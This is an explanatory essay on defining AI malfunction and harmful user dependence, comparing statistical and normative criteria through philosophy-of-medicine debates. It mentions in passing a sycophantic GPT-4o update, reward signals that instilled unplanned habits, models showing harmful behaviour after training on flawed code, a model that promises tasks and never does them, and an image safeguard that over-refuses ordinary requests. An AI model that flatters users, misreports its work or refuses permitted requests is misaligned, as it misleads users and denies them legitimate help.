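# Defining malfunction and harmful dependence in AI systems: normative versus statistical criteria

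## What do the statistical and the normative definitions each say?

When engineers say that an AI system is malfunctioning, or psychologists say that a person depends on one to a harmful degree, they are claiming that something has gone wrong, which requires a standard. A statistical standard is based on how far a state is from what is usual, and a normative standard on how far it falls short of what it ought to be.

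Suppose Ruth talks to a chatbot for five hours a day but still sleeps, works and sees her friends as much as she did before. Daniel uses one for only twenty minutes a day, but he lets it settle every personal decision, from whether to change jobs to whether to call his sister. A researcher who counts hours will pick out Ruth, while one who asks whether people still make their own decisions will pick out Daniel. The researchers could agree on every fact about both users and still disagree about which of them has a problem.

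### Two kinds of criterion

Under a statistical criterion, a state counts as abnormal if it is rare, or far from the average, in a chosen group called the reference class. The same state can therefore be abnormal in one group and normal in another. Ruth's five hours a day may be extreme among all chatbot users but near the middle for users of companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner.

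Someone also has to choose a cut-off. Medicine usually treats the outermost 5% of measured values as abnormal. Catita, Águas and Morgado (2020) point out in *Normality in medicine* that this rule fixes the share of abnormal people in advance, whatever is being measured, and that healthy people who take enough tests will eventually fail one. With ten independent tests, a healthy person's chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the same rule were applied to chatbots, the top 5% of users by hours would count as excessive users every year, even if everyone halved their use. The rule also misses problems that are widespread. Anaemia, for example, is unhealthy even though Catita and colleagues give its prevalence in the general population as 32.9%.

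Under a normative criterion, a state counts as bad or faulty if it fails to meet a standard of how things ought to be, no matter how common it is. For AI systems, such standards have three main sources.

A specification standard is what the makers wrote down. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and how staff added an instruction against this to Codex, the company's coding tool. A copy of the model that keeps mentioning goblins despite the instruction fails a specification standard, even if the user enjoys it.

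A functional standard judges a system by what it is for. *M-CARE* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI faults in the format of clinical case reports, describes a model that follows its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) so rigidly that it performs worse than it would with no prompt. The model complies with what its makers wrote but defeats their purpose in writing it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) makes the same distinction in computer engineering. It defines a system's function as what people intend the system to do. On this account, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification described the function badly.

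An evaluative standard is what is good or right for people. Suppose a company writes a specification for a chatbot that keeps lonely people company and builds it, but the chatbot keeps encouraging its users to give up on human friends. It meets the specification and still fails the evaluative standard, because it is bad for its users. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of conversations with companion chatbots, that a single supportive reply may be appropriate while a long run of replies that reinforce withdrawal may not be.

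A system malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, or when it produces unwanted effects while doing it. "Supposed to" can refer to any of these standards, so a claim that a system has malfunctioned is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

### How the two criteria cross

The choice between the statistical and normative criteria matters because rarity and harm do not always occur together. It is easy to find or imagine states that are both rare and harmful, only one of the two, or neither.

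| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | *AI system:* flattery in every copy of an update that makes a model too agreeable. *User:* learning little, in a class where nearly everyone has a chatbot do the homework. | *AI system:* wording the same answer differently each time. *User:* asking a chatbot for everyday help several times a week. |
| **Rare** | *AI system:* harmful behaviour that persists after experimenters train a model on flawed code. *User:* emotional dependence with craving and self-deception. | *AI system:* a fondness for goblins. *User:* five hours of conversation a day at no cost to the rest of life. |

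The flattery is a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *M-CARE* recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, one of its models, which by the company's own account had become excessively sycophantic. Sycophancy was usual for that model while the update was live, but unusual compared with the previous version. Changing the reference class can therefore make a common state count as rare without making it any less harmful.

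The class that hands over its homework is imaginary but plausible. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected testimonials from 290 chatbot users in the United States aged 18 to 25, and one participant reported both better grades and less learning. Whether that student is worse off depends on what school is for, not on how many classmates do the same.

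Emotional dependence seems to be rare, though the evidence is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The figure counts signs of attachment, and some of those people may not be harmed by it.

Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI granted that a single use could be harmless, even charming. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained the word nearly eighty times as often as any other response. The word was unusual across ChatGPT responses as a whole, but much less so among Nerdy ones.

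### How a language model comes to behave as it does

Nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule in favour of goblins, and understanding how a system can acquire a habit that nobody planned requires knowing a little about how companies make it. Today's chatbots run on language models, which are programs that predict the next word of a text. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) clearly describes the parts that matter for determining what state a model is in.

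A model's weights are a very large collection of numbers that determine how likely each possible next word is. In the first stage of training, the model predicts each next word in a large part of all the text that people have published, and training adjusts the weights a little whenever a prediction is off. That text includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports, which is one reason a model can produce the answers of an anxious person without any process that resembles anxiety.

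Companies then train the model further to turn it from a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Commonly, people rate the model's answers or compare two of them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like the better-rated ones more likely. The ratings are a proxy for what the company wants and can differ from it. If raters prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones, the model will become more agreeable. *M-CARE* suggests this as a possible shared cause of several faults, including a model's habit of promising to carry out tasks and never doing so.

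The goblins came from a similar kind of reward. OpenAI used a scoring signal to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or a gremlin than to answers to the same problem that did not. Creature words became more common under the Nerdy instructions, where the reward applied, and increased by nearly the same proportion in answers that the model gave without those instructions.

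Besides its weights, a model has a context, which is the text it processes during a conversation, including the company's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Starting a new conversation with nothing carried over clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged. Schulz and Scheuber use this difference to separate temporary states from lasting ones. If a chatbot turns gloomy after a user pastes in a sad story and is cheerful again in a new conversation, the text in its context caused the gloom. If the change persists in a new conversation, it is in the weights, and the model itself has changed. They classify the models that Betley and colleagues trained on flawed code as lasting cases.

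The same model can give different replies to the same context because it assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one at random. A word with a 30% chance turns up in about three runs out of ten, and one early difference can change the rest of the reply. For this reason Schulz and Scheuber insist on comparing repeated runs rather than single replies. A single bad answer may be an unlucky draw, but it may still matter a great deal. If one reply in ten thousand gives dangerous medical advice, a service that sends a million replies a day gives such advice about a hundred times. The advice is a statistical outlier, but few people would accept that as an excuse.

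### Reliance, dependence and overreliance

On the user's side the vocabulary is looser, and three words need pulling apart.

Reliance is using an AI system's output or support to decide, act or cope. It is an action, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work by Lee and See. Reliance is neither good nor bad in itself. A doctor who follows a program's suggestion relies on the program whether the suggestion is correct or mistaken.

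A person is dependent on an AI system if losing access to it would make them do markedly worse or feel distress. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with language models can disempower people, tells its raters not to confuse frequency, depth or breadth of use with dependence, and to look for distress or dysfunction when the AI is unavailable.

By that test, many people depend on something without anyone seeing it as a problem. A short-sighted driver needs glasses to drive, and a person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin to live. Diabetes is a disease, but needing insulin is not an additional disease. *Drug dependence is not addiction—and it matters* (Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman, 2021) makes the same point about medicines in general. Nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes physically dependent, meaning that they have withdrawal symptoms when they stop.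 Addiction, in which a person can't control the urge to take the drug and continues despite the harm, develops in about 8% or fewer of patients who take opioids long term for pain. Dependence is harmful only when it fails some further standard, and someone has to specify that standard for chatbots too.

Overreliance is reliance that fails a stated standard. The standard is fairly easy to state when a question has a right answer. Nguyen and colleagues observe that in research on AI-assisted decisions, people overrely when they accept output that is wrong or harmful. Comfort can't be checked against a right answer. A threshold based on intensity would require someone to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much, and Nguyen and colleagues decline to set one. They look instead for reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy. This standard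 is evaluative and has its own difficulties, since happy marriages are also exclusive, but it does specify what is supposed to be wrong with the reliance.

Dependence and overreliance can each occur without the other. If losing the chatbot would leave Ruth miserable for a month, she depends on it, though it may be doing her only good. Daniel overrelies by the standard of autonomy, but he might not be dependent. If the service closed tomorrow, he might be making up his own mind again within a week.

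### What hangs on the choice

Who gets counted depends on the criterion. Nguyen and colleagues had annotators review 114 conversations donated for research by 110 adult users of two companion services, Replika and Character.AI. The annotators found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations (about 72) and observable harm in 10.5% (about 12). A newspaper could report either figure as the rate of "unhealthy" use. We can't infer much about users at large from either one, because the donors were volunteers and harm that happens away from the screen may leave no trace in a transcript.

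Milton and colleagues found a similar gap. Of their 290 participants, 74 described themselves as dependent on chatbots, but those 74 on average disagreed with the statements that existing questionnaires use to detect dependence. Session length, which some legislation on companion chatbots relies on, did not distinguish them from the other participants, but frequency of use did. They typically turned to a chatbot several times a day, while the others did so several times a week. Each participant applied their own definition of dependence, so the questionnaires are not necessarily wrong. Some researchers prefer the word "addiction", but *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) concedes that this term has no consensus definition either, and reports that critics find too little evidence of impairment to justify it.

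Doctors' training and health insurance both need some standard of who is ill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* notes, so a wrong standard affects who gets help. Szalavitz and colleagues cite a check of the records of 520 American veterans whose files carried a diagnosis code for opioid use, abuse or dependence. Only 57.7% showed clear signs of opioid use disorder, the current diagnostic term, and nearly a fifth showed no sign of addiction and were taking a prescribed drug for chronic pain. A patient with such a label can lose the medicine, and research they also cite associates involuntary withdrawal of opioid pain treatment with three times the risk of death by overdose. The stakes with chatbots are probably lower for most people, but a daily limit on hours would be the same sort of mistake, because it would take the chatbot away from Ruth and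 leave Daniel as he is.

A statistical definition can also shift blame onto the user. Rost (2021), in *To Normalize is to Impose a Requirement on an Existence*, warns health professionals that "normal" sounds neutral but can stigmatise the people it leaves out, because most of us take it to mean both the average and the ideal. A user who is far from the average then seems to have something wrong with them. An evaluative standard at least lets us ask how the product affects the person, and Milton and colleagues point to research on design features, such as unpredictable rewards and an endless supply of new material, that weaken people's control over their use of online services.

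The same goes for faults in the system. If a model violates its specification, the people who trained and tested it are responsible. If it meets a specification that misdescribes the intended job, whoever wrote the specification is at fault. If it does the intended job and this leaves people worse off, the complaint is against those who chose the job.

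## What does the dispute over the definition of disease show?

Philosophers of medicine have argued for almost fifty years about whether a statistical criterion can define disease. Much of the argument concerns the biostatistical theory, which Christopher Boorse set out in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977). Boorse wanted a definition that a biologist could apply without deciding what is good for anyone.

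He accepted that rarity alone can't define disease, but he thought that undesirability can't define it either. Being short can spoil a person's life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. During a smallpox epidemic, a person would be lucky to catch cowpox, which protects against smallpox, but cowpox would still be a disease.

### Boorse's biostatistical theory

The theory starts from function. An organism's parts serve its goals in a hierarchy: cells make compounds, the compounds help muscles contract, and the muscles let the animal catch its prey. Boorse takes survival and reproduction to be the goals at the top, and a part's function is what it typically contributes to them. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helps keep the animal alive. If one squirrel happens to catch its tail in a crack and so avoids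 running under a car, defence against cars does not become a function of squirrels' tails, because a function must be a typical contribution.

Whether a trait is typical depends on the reference class, and Boorse compares members of the same species, sex and age group. Being unable to walk is therefore abnormal in an adult but not in a baby. Being unable to make insulin is a disease, but being unable to make vitamin C is not, because human bodies typically make insulin and never make vitamin C.

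Boorse then compares how efficiently a part performs its function with how efficiently the same part does so in the rest of the class. A part works normally if its efficiency is within or above a central region of the distribution, which Boorse chooses, and a disease is an internal state that pushes one or more functions below that region. A long-distance runner's exceptional heart is therefore healthy. An overactive thyroid gland is not, because its function is to release the amount of hormone the body needs, and it releases too much. A part must also be ready to work when needed. A haemophiliac whose family protects him from every injury still has a disease, because his blood would not clot properly if he cut himself.

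Boorse's theory combines a functional standard with a statistical criterion. The function determines what to measure and which direction is worse, and the statistics determine only how much function is enough to count as normal. Boorse maintains that both are matters of fact. On his view, calling a condition a disease does not imply that it is bad for the patient or that a doctor should treat it.

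### When everybody gets worse

Boorse concedes that the exact cut-off can only be a convention. Suppose doctors choose the lowest 5%, and they measure how fast the kidneys of 1,000 women in their forties clear waste from the blood. If the results follow a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 12, the lowest 5% are the 50 women who score below about 80.

Now suppose every woman's kidneys lose a fifth of their capacity. The average falls to 80 and the standard deviation to 9.6, so the cut-off for the lowest 5% falls to about 64. A woman who used to score 90 now scores 72, which would have counted as diseased before the decline but now counts as normal. Just over half of the women now score below the old cut-off, but only the same 50 as before count as diseased.

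Boorse saw a related difficulty in diseases that nearly everyone has. His definition already covers some of them, because it requires each part of the body to work as that part typically does. Nearly everyone has some tooth decay, but each cavity is still a departure from the typical if most people have no decay at that particular spot. For damage that is spread evenly, as when polluted air irritates everyone's lungs, Boorse tentatively added a clause under which a limit on functional ability also counts as disease if environmental agents cause it, however common it is. Under this clause, all 1,000 women would have a disease if polluted water had damaged their kidneys, but the clause would not apply if the decline had come from within their bodies.

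This may not settle the matter. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024), a reply to Jerome Wakefield, Boorse writes that nothing typical of a species is a disease. He therefore counts the typical effects of the Epstein-Barr virus, which infects perhaps 95% of adults, as normal. But he also accepts that coronary atherosclerosis, the buildup of fatty deposits in the heart's arteries, is a disease that most adults, and perhaps nearly all, have. These views are consistent only if atherosclerosis falls under the environmental clause or the point about particular spots.

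### Who belongs in the comparison?

The choice of reference class raises a different problem. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, agrees that Boorse's theory needs such classes, since a testosterone level that is normal in men usually indicates disease in a woman. But she asks why his classes are the right ones. If we compared the livers of very heavy drinkers only with one another, many damaged livers would count as healthy. If we compared short-sighted people only with one another, their eyes would count as normal. Kingma argues that Boorse can't reject short sight as a reference class on the grounds that it is a disorder, while age and sex are ordinary variation. He would be using the distinction between health and disease to define that same distinction.

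Boorse described a reference class as a natural class with a uniform functional design. Kingma finds that none of these terms separates acceptable reference classes, such as the sexes, from groups of people who share a disease. Diseases occur in nature, as the sexes do. Frequency doesn't separate them either, since short sight is very common and queen bees, which surely deserve their own class, are rare. People with a genetic syndrome can resemble one another closely, so uniformity doesn't exclude them. If "design" means whatever the genes encode, it includes Huntington's disease, and if it means whatever natural selection maintains, it includes sickle-cell anaemia.

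Kingma grants that once someone has chosen the reference classes, Boorse's theory can separate the healthy from the diseased without further value judgements. But she argues that choosing the classes is itself a value judgement. She imagines a rival theory that differs from Boorse's only in adding sexual orientation to the reference class. Homosexuality, which American psychiatry removed from its list of disorders in 1973, is a disease under Boorse's theory because it interferes with reproduction, but not under the rival theory. Kingma thinks no biological fact could settle which theory to use.

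Boorse replied in 2014 that medical usage could settle the choice of reference class without a value judgement, just as we can define a mare as an adult female horse, rather than an adult female mammal, by looking at how people use the word. Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, sides with Boorse but finds this reply unconvincing, because a critic can say that medical usage merely records what doctors value.

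Werkhoven answers the charge of circularity by separating the meaning of a definition from its justification. We can understand what is statistically typical for a woman of forty without knowing which conditions are diseases. We can then check the definition against clear cases of disease, just as a philosopher may check a theory of causation against clear cases of cause and effect. He also denies that values distinguish diseases from other conditions, since people dislike being short or ugly without regarding either as a disease.

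His most useful suggestion is a rule for choosing reference classes. If it makes sense to ask whether a condition is a disease, the condition can't define its own reference class, because we have to compare people who have it with people who don't. This excludes a class of short-sighted people. It also excludes classes based on sexual orientation, so Boorse's verdict on homosexuality still stands. Species and sex remain valid classes because it would be odd to ask whether being a parrot or being male is unhealthy.

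Age fits the rule less well. Werkhoven admits that we can in a sense ask whether it is unhealthy to be a certain age, but replies that we don't typically ask this about, say, people in their early forties. We do ask it about changes that come with old age. The prostate tends to enlarge in old men, and medicine treats this as a disease. If we compare old men only with other old men, the enlargement is normal, so choosing that class settles in advance whether it is a disease.

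In practice, doctors compare patients by more than species, sex and age. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (Binney, 2024) examines how they diagnose low bone density in children, where they also adjust for stage of puberty, bone age (the maturity of the skeleton), body size and muscle mass. A boy of fourteen who has not started puberty might have bones that are thin for his age but ordinary for his stage of development. If his puberty is merely late, comparing him with children at the same stage seems fairer, but if a disease has delayed it, that comparison could hide one of the disease's effects. The doctor therefore needs to know something about the boy's health before choosing the class used to judge it. Binney argues that doctors do use prior knowledge of health and disease to calibrate their classes, and that they also choose classes for practical purposes, such as predicting fractures.

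This is strong evidence that species, sex and age are not enough to define the classes. It is weaker evidence that values determine them, because whether late puberty harms a child's bones is a factual question. But doctors choose classes that predict fractures because fractures are bad for children, which is a value judgment.

### How bad is bad enough?

Even with the right reference class, someone has to decide how poorly a part must function before it counts as diseased. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, thinks that Boorse never meant to count a fixed share as diseased, such as the lowest 5%, which would miss most cases of a common disease. On his reading, the statistics serve only to find the median level of function in the class, and a part is diseased if it works appreciably worse than that, so the definition doesn't fix how many people can have a disease.

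Hausman also points out that we need to know a lot about how the body works before we can use statistics to identify malfunction. To judge whether Jack's overactive thyroid is working worse than Jill's underactive one, we have to find out what each hormone level does to the rest of the body, because statistics on the levels aren't enough. Hausman doesn't believe that the median is always healthy, either. If people can readily keep their teeth free of decay, then teeth without decay are the standard, even if few people have them. Severe diarrhoea is pathological however many people suffer from it.

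Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, looks for the threshold for dysfunction in how the body is organised. Each function supports others, and a part works well enough if the functions that depend on it can continue, regardless of how well the same part works in other people.

The kidney example shows how much these approaches can differ. Suppose one rule counts the lowest 5% as diseased, another counts everyone more than 20 units below the median, and a third counts everyone below 70 units, on the assumption that the rest of the body needs at least that much. The table gives the number of women out of 1,000 whom each rule would count as diseased in the original group, after every woman loses a fifth of her capacity, and after an infection instead halves the capacity of 300 women chosen at random.

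| Rule | Original group | Everyone loses a fifth | Infection halves capacity in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| More than 20 units below the median | 48 | 19 | 309 |
| Below 70 units | 6 | 149 | 304 |

The median rule detects the infection, but it does worse than the 5% rule when everyone declines. It counts fewer women as diseased than before, because the median falls by 20 units while the weakest women, who had less to lose, decline less. Hausman could reply that women should be compared with the median in an environment where the species has long sustained itself. If the decline came from new and harmful conditions, the median used for comparison would stay at 100. But we would then need a way to decide which environments are suitable for comparison, which resembles the problem of choosing a reference class.

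The rule based on need can be used to detect both changes, but only if we know how much the body needs. Schramme explains this need in terms of maintaining the organism as a whole, which is also a matter of degree, since a body may keep going for five more years or for fifty.

The line between health and disease may matter less than it seems. Schroeder observes in *Rethinking Health* that "taller than" is more basic than "tall", since a tall person is one who is taller than enough other people, and "healthier than" may be related to "healthy" in the same way. Hausman is sympathetic. If George's hip hurts too much after a couple of blocks and Peter can walk for miles, Peter's hip is healthier wherever we draw the line. But an office that awards disability payments has to decide who qualifies, and a public health service that pays only for the treatment of disease has to decide what counts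 as disease. Schramme therefore adds a partly evaluative clinical test to separate the dysfunctions that matter to medicine from the rest.

### Harmful dysfunction

According to Jerome Wakefield's *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1* (2014), a person has a disorder only if some part fails to perform its natural function and this failure harms the person. Wakefield treats dysfunction as a question of fact and harm as a value judgement, so his definition of disorder includes an evaluative test. He and Boorse disagree mainly about whether a dysfunction is enough for a disorder. They also disagree about what makes something a natural function, which Wakefield explains by natural selection.

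One of Wakefield's examples is Mary Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, a New York cook who infected many people with typhoid fever. Several of them died, but she apparently never had symptoms. Wakefield regards the bacteria multiplying inside her as a clear case of dysfunction, yet doctors and newspapers described her as free of the disease. ICD-10, a World Health Organization classification of diseases, lists typhoid carriers separately from people with typhoid fever, and does the same with symptomless HIV infection. For Wakefield, the deaths Mallon's infection caused in other people do not make it a disorder of hers.

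Wakefield also discusses situs inversus, in which the internal organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. The pathologist Matthew Baillie, who described it in 1788, called it a great deviation in nature but thought it could not affect a person's health. Wakefield considers it a dysfunction but not a disorder, because it causes no harm.

In his 2024 reply, Boorse denies that mirror-image organs are dysfunctional, since they work as well as other people's. He points out that Mallon had gallstones, which are themselves a disease, and that her death certificate listed her years as a carrier as a contributory cause. Even if she never had typhoid fever, it does not follow that she had no disease. Boorse is less sure than Wakefield that carrying the bacteria is always a dysfunction, and suspects that it depends on where and how they grow. The ICD-10 chapter that lists symptomless carriers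 also lists people who have lost limbs, who are not fully healthy. This seriously weakens Wakefield's evidence, because a condition can be listed in that chapter and still be a disorder.

Boorse then turns to diseases that can go unnoticed for years. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys more than 90% of the cells that make insulin before the classic signs appear. Emphysema, a form of lung damage, may be present in as much as half the population, but a survey that counted only diagnosed cases found it in 18 people per 1,000. The first sign of diseased heart arteries is often a fatal heart attack, and no doctor would say the victim had been in perfect health a moment earlier. Wakefield might answer that these conditions are likely to cause harm later. But he does not regard a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer as a disorder in itself, so he would have to explain why the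 risk of future harm counts for these conditions but not for the mutation.

Some skin conditions are harder cases for Wakefield. ICD-10 lists warts and cherry angiomas (small red spots that become more numerous with age) as diseases, but medical books for the public describe them as harmless. Wakefield could say that they harm people who dislike how they look, but people who don't mind them have the same skin disease.

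Boorse seems right about how medicine uses the word "disease", at least in these cases. But he allows others to add evaluative conditions to his concept and so define harmful disease, or disease that insurance should cover. We can accept his definition and still ask, as Wakefield does, whether the dysfunction makes the person worse off.

### Three claims to test

The dispute leaves three claims that we can test on machines and their users. First, a statistical criterion needs an account of function, because without one we can't say what to measure or which end of the scale is worse. Second, it needs a reference class, chosen for a reason that doesn't presuppose the verdict. Werkhoven's rule that a disputed condition can't define its own class is a good place to start. Third, harm may be a separate condition. If so, we should expect to find some failures of function that hurt nobody and some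 people who are badly off even though everything is working as it should.

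## What is a trained model supposed to do?

People make screwdrivers to turn screws, so a screwdriver that can't do this is malfunctioning. Its function comes from its makers' purpose, whereas Boorse derived the heart's function from survival and reproduction. A screwdriver can also be used to open a paint can, which Toyoshima and Jansen (2025), in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, call a use function, as opposed to the design function its makers gave it. Failing at a use the makers didn't intend isn't usually a malfunction. For example, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) point out in *On malfunctioning software* that a telephone that won't hold a door open is not a faulty doorstop.

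Floridi and colleagues distinguish two ways a tool can malfunction. In a negative malfunction, it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth will usually start the car, but it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. In a positive malfunction, the tool does its job but also has a bad side effect. One film camera took good pictures but got hot enough to burn the photographer.

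Negative malfunction depends on a reference class. A cheap dart gun only has to be as accurate as other cheap dart guns. But if we compared a broken dart gun only with other broken ones, it would count as working, just as a heavy drinker's liver would count as healthy if we compared it only with the livers of other heavy drinkers.

A tool's side effect counts as a positive malfunction if its makers could easily have avoided it, however common the effect is among similar tools. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor is faulty because its makers could easily have fitted a heat shield, whereas a petrol car's pollution is not a malfunction because the engine can't run without exhaust. Floridi and colleagues, who propose this criterion, expect that pollution may come to count as a malfunction as clean cars become available at a similar cost. On their account, this could happen while most cars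 on the road still pollute.

### Can a copy of a program malfunction?

Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program can't malfunction in either way. Suppose a programmer wants a program that multiplies two numbers but types a plus sign by mistake. Every copy will add the numbers instead. No copy works less well than the others, and each does exactly what its code specifies, so the fault lies in the design. If one copy behaves differently, the cause is outside the program, perhaps a scratched disc or an overheated processor.

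Floridi and colleagues treat side effects in the same way. In December 2007, an update to the online game EVE Online deleted boot.ini, a file that Windows uses to start up. Thorsteinsson (2007), who directed the game's software group, admitted in *About the boot.ini issue* that some players' computers could not restart. Every copy of the update contained the mistake, so there was no normal copy for comparison. Floridi and colleagues hold that only a program as a whole, rather than a single copy, can malfunction, and only by comparison with another program, real or possible, that does the same job without the side effect.

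De Haas and Houkes (2025) object in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that this argument assumes engineers have complete control over what a machine does and treats each program as self-contained. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and other programs help create and run it. A computer can therefore misbehave even when its hardware is sound and nobody made a design error. De Haas and Houkes conclude that there is often no single answer to what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it.

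This objection concerns blame more than malfunction. Code may contain a fault that no engineer could have found, and we can still identify it by comparing the code with what it was meant to do. That comparison is much harder with language models. Copies of the same weights are as alike as copies of EVE Online, so if one flatters its users, they all do. Floridi and colleagues would attribute the flattery to the design, but the weights come from training, and nobody designed them.

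### Errors of design, prediction and justification

A programmer who wants a computer to multiply writes a rule for multiplying, but a company that wants a computer to recognise wolves collects labelled photographs and runs a training program on them. The training determines what the resulting model does. For this reason, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) argue in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* that a trained model has no functional specification of its own. They consider the model together with its training data and training program, and look for errors in all three.

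Design errors occur in the data or the training program. The data may be contradictory or omit important cases, and the engineers may choose conflicting settings or forget to specify a setting. Floridi and colleagues' argument still holds for these errors, because they come from how people set up the training.

A prediction error is a mismatch between a model's answer and the truth. Buda and colleagues regard some of these as inevitable. A model learns from limited examples, and what it has to predict may depend on things nobody recorded. If two people submit identical loan applications and only one later repays, a model that gives both the same answer will be wrong about one of them. A single wrong prediction is therefore weak evidence of a malfunction. Some wrong predictions are also very strange. In one well-known experiment, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that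 people couldn't see the difference, and a good image classifier confidently labelled it a gibbon.

An error of justification is a right answer given for the wrong reason. Buda and colleagues describe a classifier trained to tell wolves from dogs, using photographs in which the wolves often stood in snow. The classifier learned to rely on the background, so it could label photographs correctly as long as the wolves were in snow and the dogs were not.

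Floridi and colleagues mention an anti-aircraft missile that works properly but misses its target, which shows that functioning well depends on having the capacity to succeed, not on succeeding on one occasion. The wolf classifier is the reverse case, since it succeeds without having the capacity. We can't tell this from its score on the photographs if the test set has the same snowy backgrounds as the training set. We have to know that it is supposed to recognise wolves, and that detecting snow is not a way of doing that.

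### Which distribution is correct?

Many AI systems give different answers to the same request, so Buda and colleagues consider judging a system by the distribution of its outputs. A tester compares this distribution with a reference distribution, and the system fails if the two are too far apart. Someone has to choose the reference, so the criterion is not purely statistical.

Buda and colleagues imagine a system that classifies faces as male or female and was trained only on men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. A man with feminine features then uses it. If the system labels him female, it agrees with its training data but is wrong about him. If it labels him male, it is right, but nothing in the training data seems to justify the answer. We could call either result an error, depending on whether we compare it with the training data or with the man's actual sex.

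Designers may also want a system to match neither its training data nor the real world. Suppose that 10% of the surgeons in an image generator's training pictures are women, that 30% of real surgeons are, and that the designers want equal numbers of women and men. If the generator draws 30 women in 100 pictures of surgeons, it matches the real world exactly, but it draws 20 more women than it would if it matched its training data and 20 fewer than the designers want. Measuring these differences precisely does not establish which of the three proportions the generator should match.

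### Written behaviour documents

Companies have tried to supply the missing specification. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave, including towards users who rely on them. A model that breaks a clear rule in such a document fails a specification standard, and this is enough to settle many everyday complaints.

But neither document directly determines a model's behaviour, as code does for an ordinary program. A model's weights come from training, which may only partly produce the behaviour that the document describes. The documents are also incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything that users will ask. A company can cover more cases by stating general principles, such as honesty, but someone has to interpret them, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a tactful omission is dishonest.

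Both companies have also revised their documents. If a revision forbids something a model already does, the model becomes faulty without any change in its weights. Similarly, the habit of mentioning goblins appeared before OpenAI told Codex not to mention them.

Buda and colleagues suggest that an unforeseen use is a malfunction only if the specification explicitly forbids it. One of their examples is Tatsuo Horiuchi, who retired in 2000 and began painting in the spreadsheet program Excel because he didn't want to pay for graphics software. Excel's developers had not planned for this, but they later promoted his technique and improved the drawing tools. Also in 2000, a student in Manila used macros, small programs that run in Microsoft's software, to spread the ILOVEYOU virus, which infected about a tenth of the computers connected to the internet. Microsoft later blocked macros in downloaded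 files by default.

The rule gives a sensible result for Horiuchi's paintings. But at first nobody had forbidden the virus either, so the rule implies that the first computers to spread it were not malfunctioning. It also implies that a chatbot that found a new way to harm people would be working properly until its makers updated their document. They would presumably update it because of the harm, so they would be applying an evaluative standard before they had a specification standard to apply.

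### Users who want different things

If the makers' documents are not enough, we might look to everyone who uses the system. *Bias and Miscomputation* (Manganini, 2025) reaches this view through a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose a designer tests a program only on the numbers 2 and 2, and it answers 4. The result fits addition and multiplication equally well. More tests would rule out one of these, but any finite set of tests fits countless other rules that differ only on untested numbers. Manganini argues that the designer's intentions don't settle which rule is correct, because the designer has also thought about only finitely many cases. She proposes that a system is correct when it meets the requirements that its users converge on in a particular context.

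This works well for a calculator, because everyone wants the same answers from it. Buda and colleagues, who hold a similar view, unintentionally show how hard it is to apply to generative AI. They asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for "a person holding a spoon" and "a person holding a fork", and it produced realistic pictures of both. When they asked for a person holding a knife, it produced cartoon characters, including a tomato, holding wooden spoons. They suspect that automatic safeguards against violent or prejudiced pictures caused this. When they added "in the kitchen" to the request, it produced realistic pictures of people holding knives.

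The cartoons are an easy case because they were no use to anyone. A harder case would be a safeguard that works exactly as the company wants but refuses a picture that a cookery teacher needs for a lesson. The company's requirement conflicts with the teacher's, and we can't tell from the theory which one the system ought to meet.

Even when a user and a company agree on what a model should do, their agreement might not be enough. Daniel wants his chatbot to make his decisions, and the company that runs it may be happy to keep a regular customer. They agree on what the chatbot should do, but Daniel still stops making up his own mind.

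### What training selected for

A third possible source is training. Wakefield explains the functions of organs by natural selection. On his account, hearts pump blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and had offspring. Training also selects, because it favours answers that score well, so we might conclude that a model's function is to give such answers.

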